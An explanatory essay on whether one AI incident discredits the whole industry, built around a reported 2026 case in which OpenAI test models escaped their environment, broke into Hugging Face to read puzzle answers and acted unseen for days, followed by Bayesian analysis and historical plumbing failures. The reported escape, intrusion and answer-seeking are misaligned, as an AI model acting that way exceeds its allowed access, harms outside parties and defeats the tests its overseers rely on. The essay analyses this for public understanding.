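# The plumbing analogy for AI incidents: what one failure says about the whole industry

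## What does the plumbing analogy claim about AI incidents?

The plumbing analogy is an argument about how far blame should spread after an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm. People who use it say that a failure by one AI system or company no more discredits AI than one bad plumber discredits plumbing. The wording has no known first author. The analogy is one of many arguments that attribute an accident to one careless worker, firm or customer and clear everyone else. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it.

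People had plenty of opportunities to argue this way in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Within days, commentators drew opposite lessons from the event.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A plumber floods a house.
2. The householder blames that plumber, and nobody concludes that plumbing is a bad idea.
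3. An AI system that causes harm stands to AI as the plumber stands to plumbing.
4. So people should blame that system, or the company behind it, and not AI.

Step 2 is true because of what people already know about plumbing. From lifelong experience with taps and drains, they know that most jobs by most plumbers end without a flood. They also assume that other plumbers had no special reason to make the same mistake, such as leaving a joint loose. Step 3 relies on the unstated assumption that both points also hold for AI. The conclusion follows if AI has a comparable record and its failures are as separate from one another as loose joints are. Otherwise, the story about the flooded house doesn't support it.

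Step 4 has a further difficulty in the words "or the company behind it". A plumber does the work and also answers for it, whereas an AI model does the work but a company trains it, tests it and decides how closely to watch it. Treating the model as the bad plumber therefore leaves out the company's part. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to talk of "rogue" agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for this reason. They argue that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour and neglect the design environment and management's decisions risk making the company's defence for it.

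### Three conclusions and the support each needs

People use the analogy to defend at least three conclusions: that the technology is sound, that other companies are not implicated, and that the industry needs no new common rules. People often present these conclusions together, but they rest on different evidence.

To judge whether the technology is sound, one has to weigh how often AI systems fail for a given amount of use, how bad the failures are, how valuable the use is, and whether engineers can fix the faults they find. A single incident provides very little evidence about these factors, whoever caused it.

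Whether an AI incident at one company implicates others depends on what caused it. The useful evidence is what the companies have in common: similar models, test environments and habits of supervision. A long record of benefits does not help answer the question. If every plumber in town fitted the same defective valve, plumbing would still be a good idea, but the first flood would be a reason to worry about all of their work.

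A dispute after the July break-in depended on this point. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models that escaped were OpenAI's own and not open-weight, so a ban would have mostly affected products that had no part in the event. Safety advocates reply, as Perrigo describes it, that open-weight models trail closed ones by only three to six months and that users can sometimes strip out their guardrails. Whether or not this justifies a ban, it is the right kind of reply because it is about something that other companies' products will share with the ones that failed.

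The case against new rules depends on whether existing law and self-interest already give companies enough reason to prevent the harm. Someone can believe that they do without believing that the failure was a freak event. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, argued that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. Someone can also support new rules without believing that the whole industry is unsound. Many places license plumbers because householders cannot tell a bad one in advance, even though nobody there thinks plumbing is unsound or that plumbers all fail together.

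### Where the fault lies

Any failure is evidence about some group of systems, and the word "class" will serve for that group. The class might be the copies of one model, one company's products, all frontier models (the most capable ones), or all AI. Which class is the right one depends on the level at which the fault lies. The July break-in could illustrate every level:

| Level of the fault | What it would mean for the July break-in | What else the failure would bear on |
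|---|---|---|
| One run | Chance led the agents down a path they would almost never take again | Very little |
| One model | Training left the model ready to break rules to reach a goal | Every copy of that model |
| One company | Staff built a leaky test environment and did not watch it | The company's other models and tests |
| A shared practice | Many companies test hacking skill in similar environments with similar gaps | Every company that tests this way |
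| The technology | Systems trained to reach goals find routes their makers did not foresee | All AI built in this way |

An incident can have causes at more than one level. An escape may require both a model inclined to attempt it and a security gap left by staff, in which case fixing either would have prevented it. Two people can therefore blame different levels and both be right about the cause, yet disagree about how widely the lesson applies. The level people blame also affects which remedy they choose. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argued that the real lesson of the breach was not that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

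Probability can make the disagreement more exact. Two failures are independent when one does not change the chance of the other, and correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of a serious escape in a given year. If the failures are independent, both companies will have one in about 1% of years. If both have one in 6% of years, the failures are strongly correlated, and news of an escape at one company should raise the estimate for the other from 10% to 60%. The plumbing analogy works best when failures are independent, because an escape at one company then leaves the estimate for the other at 10%.

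Correlated failures often have a common cause, one fault or condition that raises the chance of failure in many systems at once, as the defective valve does. Failures can also spread directly from one member of a group to the next. The proverb about bad apples was originally a warning about this kind of spread. In Chaucer's *Cook's Tale*, a master recalls that a rotten apple is better out of the hoard than left to rot the rest. People now say "just a few bad apples" to mean that the rest of the barrel is fine.

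### Arguments of this kind in 2026

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave one of the fullest defences of AI after the break-in, in a September interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Don’t ship the product’* that Huang traced the incident to two engineering problems. One was containment, the technical barriers between an AI system under test and outside systems. The other was alignment, by which he meant specifying how software must not pursue a goal. He said a company should not ship a product that is not ready.

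Klein pointed out that OpenAI was still testing the system and had not shipped it. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese-language account of the interview, Huang answered that the lab should find the root cause, work out a solution and improve its process so that the failure does not recur. In an October interview, which Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, Huang said that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all the incidents so far. He compared the situation to the early consumer internet, when clicking on a website could infect a PC, until browsers began to isolate websites from the rest of the machine.

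So far this is close to the plumbing argument, which blames bad workmanship rather than the technology. But Huang added a condition that defenders of plumbing never add. If the labs say that they have no way to contain their experiments, he told Klein, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Under that condition, evidence could show that the technology, or at least the way labs develop it, is unsound.

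Huang did not confine the fault to OpenAI. According to Dina, he said that most labs put 80% of their effort into capability, whereas Nvidia puts about 80% into verification. He was criticizing a shared practice, so it is a misreading to cite him as evidence that OpenAI's competitors are not at fault. His position on regulation is mixed. He backed outside safety auditors, but he also said, "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026).

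Huang has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, notes that fast AI development sells Nvidia's chips and that more security work would too. In late September Nvidia released a platform for containing and monitoring agents, and one of its vice presidents said that, from what the company knew, the platform could have stopped the breach if labs had been using it early on. This doesn't make Huang wrong about containment, but a claim that the breach was preventable carries less weight when it comes from a company that sells a product for preventing breaches.

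Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended AI on different grounds. He told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology and for people's agency, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*. He would not give up those gains even for a guarantee against hacking, fraud and abuse, because he expects people to do far more good than bad with AI.

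As in the plumbing analogy, Altman does not let particular harms condemn the technology, but he does not blame them on a bad plumber. He expects wide use to keep causing some harm, so his argument does not depend on the incidents being isolated or independent, only on the total harm staying small beside the benefits. Nolan quotes him as expecting "orders of magnitude" more good than harm, which is a forecast, not a count. Huang rejected this trade-off altogether ("We should not accept any of them"), which is understandable given his belief that the incidents were avoidable.

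Altman made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Perrigo reports that in the July break-in, OpenAI's models acted without employees' direction and, for several days, without their knowledge. Whether the exception covers the break-in depends on whether it was a tolerable hack or a small loss of control.

*AI Isn't That Dangerous*, by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), is the closest match to the plumbing analogy. Gyges argues that there was one big incident in July, that it happened because nobody was paying attention, and that companies have mostly learned to pay attention since. Airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants, on this view, also depend on people paying attention. The premise that July stands alone is weaker than it seems, since Hong was already reporting accounts of rogue agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in early October. Gyges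 also defends only the technology, not the companies as a group, which are described in the essay's subtitle as "reasonably dangerous", mainly because of surveillance and concentrated money and power.

Other writers move the blame to the customer. LinuxJedi's *AI didn’t destroy your company, your processes did* compares AI incidents to the case of an engineer at the British internet provider PlusNet who typed a command into the wrong terminal and wiped out all the customers' email. The post argues that an employee with enough access can destroy a company's data, and that an AI system that does so is only the first thing to bring down an already fragile setup. R Street's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* makes a similar argument about misuse, saying that AI providers should not be punished for it because nobody would punish a library for lending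 a bigot the books that inspired his actions. The library comparison does not fit the July case, because the AI systems themselves broke in, and books cannot act on their own.

Blaming the customer also makes it harder for others to learn from an incident. Surfing Complexity's *Flipping the bozo bit on flips the learning off* (2026) discusses an AI-related incident at PocketOS involving a delete function that its vendor, Railway, had exposed. Readers who decide that PocketOS's staff were irresponsible, and that they themselves are more careful, learn nothing from it. The blog calls this habit "distancing through differencing". Railway instead made its system safer, which can help customers who never had the accident.

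The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* took the opposite view, generalizing from the one hack to AI as a whole and granting that "AI doomers" who call for more oversight "have a point". Its headline reverses the plumbing analogy by assuming that the whole trade shares the fault, whereas the analogy assumes that only the one plumber is at fault. The article does have one piece of support besides the hack, which is OpenAI's own statement that it expects such events to become more common. Its claim is also weaker than a condemnation of the technology, since a householder may decline to trust an unfamiliar trade well before there is enough evidence to condemn it. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face shows AI is getting too hard to contain*, drew a similarly broad lesson but addressed it to AI companies, which in her view need to accept uncomfortable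 trade-offs to make their models more secure.

*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), published on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, makes a better argument for the wide reading. It says the implications are "much more general than one particular model or one particular company", because modern models share a tendency to do what people ask in ways that people neither expect nor want. OpenAI's agents, given a set of test puzzles to solve, broke into Hugging Face because they thought they could read the answers there. Since the argument is about a shared cause, an opponent would have to show that other companies' models lack the tendency or that those companies contain it better, not just that OpenAI was careless.

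## How much can one failure tell us about a whole class?

How much we can learn about a class from one member depends on how much its members vary. A chemist who finds that one piece of an unfamiliar metal conducts electricity can be fairly sure that other pieces do too, but a visitor who meets one heavy man on an island learns very little about what the other islanders weigh. People who use the plumbing analogy treat an AI failure like the islander's weight, as weak evidence about other AI systems, while their critics think it is strong evidence, as with the metal.

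In 1843, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases any number of agreeing instances establish almost nothing. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, tested whether ordinary people already know part of the answer. They asked 46 University of Michigan students, most of whom had never taken a college statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. The students read about a blue bird, the shreeble, that nested in a eucalyptus tree, a brown-skinned, obese man of the Barratos tribe, and a rare element, floridium, that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Some students read about one example of each, and others about 3 or 20 that all agreed. Each student then estimated what percentage of all shreebles,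 Barratos men or floridium samples would share each property.

After a single example, the most common estimate was 100% for both properties of floridium and for the skin colour of the Barratos. The estimates for obesity and for the birds were lower, even after students had read 20 matching examples. Extra examples clearly raised the estimates for obesity but made no real difference for floridium or skin colour, because one had already been enough.

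The students' reasons fit this pattern. For conductivity, 31 of the 46 said that samples of an element are alike, and their average estimate was 98%. For obesity, 31 said that people vary, and their average was 53%. The five who thought the tribe was uniform in weight gave an average of 79%. The estimates therefore followed each student's beliefs about variability, not just the topic.

The Barratos man was strong evidence about his tribe's skin colour but weak evidence about its members' weight. The members of a class therefore have to be alike in the property at issue, not just alike in general. How far one instance supports a generalization depends largely on how much that kind of thing varies in that kind of property, an answer to Mill for which Nisbett and colleagues cite *Variability and confirmation* (Thagard and Nisbett, 1982).

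But beliefs about variability can be wrong, and they are easy to shift. In 1980 Quattrone and Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a man making a small choice, such as whether to wait alone or in company, and asked what 100 others had chosen. Students generalized more from the man when they believed he attended the other university. People know how varied their own group is but can imagine that outsiders are much the same. Nisbett and colleagues found a similar but only marginally significant difference among 115 Michigan students. They also got students to generalize more by first having them list the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions on campus, which drew attention to how alike the students were. Likewise, people who know little about AI companies may see them as more alike than people who work at one do.

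### Facts that license the inference

*A Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher of science Norton (2003), explains why no general rule can separate the metal from the islander. Norton compares the inference that all samples of bismuth melt at 271°C because some do with the inference that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The two have the same form, but chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, while the second is fragile because "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton argues that the first inference is justified by the fact that samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties.

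Norton argues that requiring the class to be uniform does not repair the rule, because nobody can say in general what "uniform" means except that it describes the classes for which the inference works, which is circular. His slogan is "All induction is local." In his later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he adds that the facts that license inductions in different fields cannot be combined into one universal system. If he is right, "one failure proves nothing about the rest" and "where there is one failure there are more" are each true in some fields and false in others. McCaskey, in *Reviving Material Theories of Induction*, agrees that the search for a purely formal rule has caused trouble, but says that the alternative is much older than Norton supposes and runs from Aristotle to the nineteenth century.

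The facts that license generalizing from one sample to a whole class can have exceptions. Sulfur, for example, is an element, but it comes in several forms with different melting points. People also have to discover these facts. Norton points out that before modern chemistry emerged in the late eighteenth century, it was hard to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Similarly, someone who knows that two AI products run on the same underlying model has a reason to expect them to share a fault, while someone who sees only the brand names has to guess.

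Russell (1986), in *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, describes a traveller who meets her first Italian, hears him speak Italian and concludes that all Italians speak it. When she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She already knows that most people in a country tend to speak the same language and that almost every social group uses a variety of names. Russell requires such background regularities to be supported by evidence from other cases. Similarly, someone who argues that an incident at one AI company implicates the others because they share its faults needs some evidence, besides the incident, that they do share them.

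### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let F stand for a class-wide fault, such as a defect in a part that every system in the class uses, and let E stand for the evidence that one system has failed. Then:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F) is the prior, the probability of the fault before seeing the evidence. P(E | F) is the probability of the evidence if the fault exists, and P(E | not F) is its probability if the fault does not.

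Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a class-wide fault is 10%. Each system has a 50% chance of failing in a year if the fault exists and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Failures are independent once we know whether the fault exists. An observer picks one system in advance, and it fails during the year.

Out of 1,000 classes like this one, 100 would have the fault, and the chosen system would fail in 50 of those. It would also fail in 18 of the 900 classes without the fault. So 50 of the 68 failures, or about 74%, would come from classes with the fault. One failure therefore raises the probability of a class-wide fault from 10% to about 74%.

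For plumbing, long experience has made a hidden fault common to all plumbers very unlikely. If we set the prior probability of such a fault at 0.1%, the same calculation raises it to about 2.4%. A householder whose plumber floods the kitchen is therefore right to go on trusting plumbers, even though the evidence is of the same kind as before.

In both cases the failure multiplied the odds of a fault by 25, which is 50% divided by 2%. Anyone whose prior is above about 4% will therefore conclude that the fault is more likely than not. Much of the disagreement over whether one failure discredits an industry could arise because some people have priors above 4% and others below it.

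One system's failure also raises the chance that the others will fail. With the 10% prior, any given system has a 6.8% chance of failing within the year, which rises to about 37% after another system fails. For the plumbers, the chance rises from about 2% to just over 3%. The failures are correlated only because we don't know whether the fault exists. If we knew, one failure wouldn't change the chance of another.

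### News that someone has failed

The observer in this example chose the system before it failed, the way a homeowner chooses a plumber. People rarely learn about AI failures this way. They read that a company's system has done harm, and they would have read about a different company if its system had failed instead. So they learn only that at least one member of the class failed.

This is weaker evidence, because with enough members somebody will fail whether or not there is a class-wide fault. With n members, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98ⁿ without the fault and 1 − 0.5ⁿ with it. Keeping the prior at 10% gives these results:

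| Members of the class | Chance of at least one failure without the fault | Chance with the fault | Probability of the fault after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 10% | 97% | 53% |
| 20 | 33% | almost 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 11% |

Learning the name of the company that failed does not bring the figure back to 74%. If the companies are otherwise alike, the newspaper would have printed whichever name it had, so the name carries no information about the fault.

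Plumbing has many thousands of practitioners, so at least one of them floods a house every year, however good the valves are. A report of one flood rightly doesn't change the reader's opinion of plumbing. Only a few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. If serious failures are rare at a sound lab, a report of one at a frontier lab is much closer to the second row of the table than to the last. The plumbing analogy assumes a low prior and a very large number of practitioners, two advantages that AI may not have.

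The first report is only part of the evidence, because whether the other four companies fail matters too. On these figures, if exactly one of the five has failed by the end of the year, the probability of the fault drops to about 16%. If two or more have failed, it rises to about 96%. A lack of reported failures at the other four is reassuring only if their failures would have become public, and companies do not report everything.

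People can judge a large trade at least as easily as a small one, but they have to count its failures. Among 100 members, we would expect about 2 failures a year without the fault and about 50 with it. Anyone with the full count could tell these cases apart, but a single report is almost useless for doing so.

People easily overlook how a sample reached them. Nisbett and colleagues gave 157 students a story about David L., who is choosing between two colleges. His friends at a liberal arts college like it, and his friends at an Ivy League university have many complaints. David visits each for a day and gets the opposite impressions. Of the students who read this version, 74% recommended the university, which meant trusting one day's visit over the friends' long experience. In another version, David chose what to see by dropping a pencil on lists of classes and activities, and the figure fell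 to 56%. The random choice made his visit a better sample, but it also reminded the students that a day on campus is a sample. A news story about a rogue AI agent doesn't remind readers that the incident is a sample too.

### Where the prior comes from

The difference between 74% and 2.4% came entirely from the prior, which somebody had to supply. Norton objects to Bayesian reasoning in general for this reason. Whether a white swan supports the claim that all swans are white depends on how likely one would be to see a white swan if the claim were false, and Bayes' rule does not provide that probability. In his view, "a mythical prior probability distribution" determines in advance how much any later evidence will count.

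Part of the answer is that people can learn priors of this kind from other classes. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) starts from an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. A single black marble from a new bag then makes it reasonable to think that the whole bag is black. The earlier bags showed that bags in this stack tend to hold marbles of one colour, though not which colour the new bag would hold.

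Kemp and colleagues built a statistical model that learns at both levels and gave it data based on the Barratos task, covering 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Everyone within a tribe had the same skin colour, and the model then learned almost as much about a new tribe's colour from one brown member as it would have from 20. Obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40% across the tribes. One obese member of a new tribe barely changed the model's estimate, and it needed many before it estimated that most of the tribe was obese. A simpler model that learned about each tribe separately learned nothing about a new tribe from the 20 earlier ones.

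The same method would give a prior for AI if there were 20 AI industries to compare, but there is only one. The prior has to come from other technologies, or from the record of which earlier AI faults turned out to be general, and someone has to judge which of these cases resemble the present one. That judgement needs support too. Kemp and colleagues fix the assumptions at the top level of their model in advance, and Russell concedes that the chain of background regularities must end in simply counting instances. Borrowing a prior makes the problem more manageable, because there is more evidence to draw on, but does not solve it.

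Two people with different priors will also converge as evidence accumulates. If a second system fails, also picked in advance, the person who started at 10% now puts the probability of the fault at nearly 99%, and the person who started at 0.1% puts it at about 38%. After a third such failure, the more sceptical person is at 94%. In this respect, the plumbing analogy is a reasonable starting position, but a short run of failures could overturn it.

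They converge only because they agree on the 2% and the 50%. A defender of AI who thinks such failures are equally likely with or without a common fault will not change their view, however many occur. This may be why people on opposite sides of an argument about AI incidents can read the same reports without either side shifting. If so, more incidents will not resolve the disagreement, and they would have to investigate what causes the failures.

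### Which class to choose

The calculation also took the class for granted. Every system belongs to many classes, and the answer can depend on which one we use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, say it arises when a case falls into two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the rates in the two classes differ.

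One of their examples asks whether Alfred paid to enter a rodeo that most people entered without paying. The probability that he did not pay is 99% based on everyone at the rodeo, 10% based on the former Boy Scouts there, and 33% based on the Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. Using the narrowest class that fits him doesn't help, because he is its only member and there is no record to consult.

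The OpenAI models behind the July break-in pose the same difficulty. They belong to the class of OpenAI's models, which includes chatbots that are never used in hacking tests, and to the class of models undergoing hacking tests, which includes other companies' models. The narrowest class, containing only these models in that test, has a failure rate of one in one and is no use for predicting anything else.

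*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the problem of choosing a reference class remains even if probabilities are only degrees of belief, because people still have to work out which objective facts should constrain their beliefs, and choosing a class means choosing among those facts.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions made in bulk. Suppose two statistical models fit the same records equally well but give different predictions for many patients. Those patients form a class of their own. Comparing both sets of predictions with the patients' outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong about that class, and someone can then correct it. Large disagreements between well-supported models therefore cannot last over many predictions, although the problem remains for any single person. Their result might help a company predict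 which of its agents' many tasks will go wrong. It helps much less in judging whether five companies share a fault, since five cases are too few for this kind of checking.

An investigator has to find the cause of an AI failure before statistics can be of much use. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few of the members were, so race did carry some statistical information. But every attendant wore a uniform and Franklin did not, and the uniform was the better guide because it came with the job. Similarly, the class "AI companies" may be much too wide, or it may leave out a hospital that runs the same faulty software.

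The choice of class also determines how many members it has. An industry with five companies may run an enormous number of separate agents. News of one failure can be strong evidence if the members are companies, but if they are runs, it is almost no evidence about the typical run, because with so many runs, one was bound to go wrong. A critic who counts companies and a defender who counts runs can therefore both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

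### The kind of failure

So far the evidence has been only that a system failed, but how it failed can matter more. A leak from a worn washer is about as likely in a town with a defective brand of valve as in a town without one, so it isn't evidence of a defective brand. A valve that has split along a seam is better evidence. If a particular kind of failure has a 50% chance of occurring with the class-wide fault and only a 0.1% chance without it, then one such failure in a system picked in advance raises the probability of the fault from the 10% prior to 98%. Even with the plumbers' prior of 0.1%, it raises the probability to about 33%, which is high enough to justify an inspection.

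A milder fault would be much harder to detect from one failure. If it only doubled each system's chance of failing, from 2% to 4%, one failure would raise the probability of a shared fault from a prior of 10% to about 18%. Many shared causes may be worth fixing even though a single failure gives little evidence of them.

Heavy use weakens the evidence too. The example gave a sound system a 2% chance of failing in a year, but a company whose agents carry out a vast number of tasks may be likely to have some failure however careful it is. If a sound company had a 50% chance and a company with the fault had a 90% chance, a failure at a company picked in advance would raise the prior from 10% to only 17%. For the same reason, a failure that everybody already expects of the whole class, such as a chatbot inventing a book title, adds little evidence.

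An AI incident, like the Barratos man, can also be evidence about more than one property. The July break-in is evidence about how models behave when a forbidden route leads to their goal, and about how well one company had closed off its test environment. Models trained in similar ways may behave almost identically in that situation, while how well test environments are closed off may vary between companies as much as body weight does among islanders.

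## Has plumbing itself had failures that reached beyond one plumber?

The calculation for plumbers started from a 0.1% chance that they all share a hidden fault. Everyday experience makes a low figure reasonable, because most plumbers work separately and a leak soon shows on the ceiling.

Cities and states also help by licensing plumbers, writing codes for how to build a system, and sending inspectors to check the work. *Plumbing and Public Health* (Cronkright and Miller, 1940), a US Public Health Service bulletin, describes several such arrangements. A 1933 Minnesota law required plumbers in towns of 5,000 people or more to hold a state licence. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, new piping had to pass a pressure test in front of an inspector.

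But these conditions don't always hold. Large buildings connect one household's pipes to another's. In the SARS outbreak at Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing estate, droplets from the drains entered the ventilation and reached other rooms, according to *Drainage systems, an occluded source of sanitation related outbreaks*. Some damage is also invisible, and careful plumbers may all install the same faulty part.

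### The Chicago hotels

In August 1933, during the Chicago World's Fair, doctors reported two cases of amoebic dysentery from the Congress Hotel. The parasite that causes the disease spreads through food or water contaminated with faeces. In *The Chicago Epidemic of Amoebic Dysentery in 1933*, Bundesen (1934), who led the city's Board of Health, gave other health officers a frank account of how the board misread the outbreak.

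Five people had caught the disease in 1926 at a hotel across the street. Investigators had blamed infected kitchen staff and removed them, and the cases stopped. In 1933 the board did the same at the Congress, where it examined 364 food handlers, found 26 infected and sent them away. Reported cases fell in September, and in October Bundesen's colleagues presented a paper on the two outbreaks. They had blamed the illness on a few infected workers, much as someone using the plumbing analogy blames a flood on one bad plumber.

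The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. *The Occurrence of Infestations with E. histolytica Associated with Water-Borne Epidemic Diseases* (Hardy and Spector, 1935) cites 18 American surveys in which an average of 11.6% of people carried the parasite. The 26 infected workers were about 7% of those examined. Such surveys are only roughly comparable, but the board would probably have found carriers in any large hotel kitchen, whether or not the guests were ill.

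A newspaper report of the October paper prompted an Indianapolis doctor to mention several patients who had stayed at the Congress. The board then wrote to former hotel guests, eventually sending more than 122,000 questionnaires. The replies revealed cases among people who checked in after the infected staff had left. Some food handlers who tested negative in August were positive by November, which suggests they were catching the parasite at the hotel. Bundesen recalled that it "painfully dawned on us" that the main source was still in the hotel.

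Between November and April, inspectors found cross-connections, links through which waste could enter the drinking water, many of them hidden in walls and ceilings. The hotel put in more than a mile of new pipe. By June 1934, the board had traced no case to a stay at either hotel that began after the repairs. Cronkright and Miller give a later count of 1,409 cases and 98 deaths. In Bundesen's provisional figures, about two-thirds of the cases were outside Chicago. Some patients had needless operations because their doctors misdiagnosed them with appendicitis.

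The board had made a preliminary check of the water in August and found nothing suspicious. Trust in plumbing then made it easier to believe that kitchen workers were spreading the parasite. In November 1933, TIME's *Medicine* column said that in the United States, with its "well-guarded water and sewage systems", food handlers were the main way it spread. People who thought a plumbing fault so unlikely had little reason to open the walls and check the pipes.

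Hardy and Spector also report that some investigators hesitated to blame polluted drinking water for the outbreak, because sewage had contaminated drinking water many times before without causing any recognized outbreak of amoebic dysentery. A second case followed a fire at Chicago's Union Stockyards in May 1934. To fight the fire, the stockyards company drew water from a sewer, believing it could reach only the high-pressure fire mains. Investigators later found open cross-connections to the pipes that filled the cattle troughs, and firemen and spectators had drunk from those troughs.

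The fire led to 69 cases of typhoid and 11 deaths. Hardy and Spector also found the dysentery parasite in 62% of the severely ill firemen they tested, compared with 16% of firemen who had not been at the fire. Eleven other people, mostly or entirely spectators, apparently developed amoebic dysentery. The second failure made the explanation of the first more credible, although the two sites had different pipes and owners.

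### How widely buildings shared the fault

The guests who fell ill in other cities had caught the disease in the same two hotels. Their number measures how much harm the fault did, but not how many other buildings had it. To learn that, someone had to inspect buildings with no known cases.

Many of the defects that inspectors then looked for cause harm only occasionally. One example is back-siphonage. If water pressure drops far enough, for instance when a main breaks, a pipe can suck water back from any basin whose inlet is underwater. Hunter, Golden and Eaton (1938), in *Cross-Connections in Plumbing Systems*, explain that this generally takes two or more unusual conditions at once, such as a loss of pressure, a blocked drain that floods the basin, and an open or leaking tap. A badly designed basin can therefore work for years without harming anyone, and those years are weak evidence that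 it is safe.

Cronkright and Miller collected the results of several inspections:

| Place | What inspectors counted | Share with a possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings in New York | 21,928 fixtures | 67.7% |
| Federal buildings in Detroit | 2,736 fixtures | 75.0% |
| Five Massachusetts state institutions | 3,525 fixtures | 30% |
| Downtown San Francisco | Buildings | About 30% |

These figures count fixtures and buildings where contamination could happen under some conditions. Such defects were very common, but known harm was rare. Cronkright and Miller also sent a questionnaire to 130 state and city health officers. Apart from Chicago, they learned of only three outbreaks that anyone had blamed on plumbing inside a building: typhoid at an Indiana convent, typhoid at a St Paul laundry, and two cases of lead poisoning at a Baltimore factory. They suspected that others had escaped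 notice, because these diseases take time to appear and small outbreaks get little investigation. The five Chicago cases of 1926 may be an example.

Many of these defects came from the design of the fixtures rather than from poor workmanship. Manufacturers were selling bathtubs and washbasins with inlets below the rim, so even a plumber who installed one well created a hazard. When Cronkright and Miller rated five New York office buildings, the two newest had the most hazardous fixtures, though better pipework and steadier pressure largely offset the danger. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still warns that even people with piping experience fail to recognize cross-connections.

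### What the outbreak changed

Specialists had known about the danger for decades. Hunter and colleagues note that the New England Water Works Association discussed cross-connections as early as 1894. According to Cronkright and Miller, the Chicago outbreak finally made health officials, waterworks and the plumbing trade in general recognize the danger of defective fixtures.

After the Chicago outbreak, Baltimore's health department retrained its plumbing inspectors and began to reinspect hotels, hospitals, offices and factories. The department prevented or removed 195 cross-connections in 1933 and 1,669 in 1937. Connecticut started inspections to prevent a similar outbreak. The American Water Works Association decided in 1934 that any hotel wanting to host its annual convention must first supply a certified plan of its water and drain pipes.

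New codes also changed how plumbers installed ordinary fixtures. One of the main remedies was the air gap, the space between the mouth of the tap and the highest level that water in the basin can reach. The engineer F. M. Dawson recommended a gap of at least twice the diameter of the inlet, so a half-inch tap needs at least one inch. From January 1938, Detroit required water supplies to enter above the rim or, where that wasn't practical, to have a device to stop back-siphonage. Most of the new codes covered only new work, but New Hampshire's also applied to existing hospitals, schools and buildings of four or more storeys. Officials imposed these rules on plumbers and owners who had no connection with the Chicago hotels because they took the outbreak as evidence about a method of construction.

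### A plastic and a metal

Builders used a plastic called polybutylene for water pipes in the 1970s and 1980s. The Spokesman-Review's *Leaky Pipe Settlement Is No Drop In The Bucket* (1995) put the number of homes with the pipe at about 1 million houses and up to 6 million mobile homes and apartments. Plumbers liked it because it was cheap and easy to bend around corners, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Judge OKs $950 Million Deal in Leaky Pipe Suit* (1995). Homeowners who sued said that chlorine and other chemicals made it leak.

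In 1993, a San Diego jury ordered Shell Chemical and two other companies to pay almost $50 million in punitive damages to 41 homeowners and a builder over pipe systems that had popped open without warning (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Two years later, a Tennessee judge approved a settlement in *Cox v. Shell Oil*, under which Shell and Hoechst Celanese committed $950 million to repairs and new pipes. Public Justice, a legal group that led the case, puts the eventual cost at over $1.14 billion. Both companies had supplied raw materials to the makers of the plumbing parts and denied liability, so the settlement is not a court's finding that the plastic was defective.

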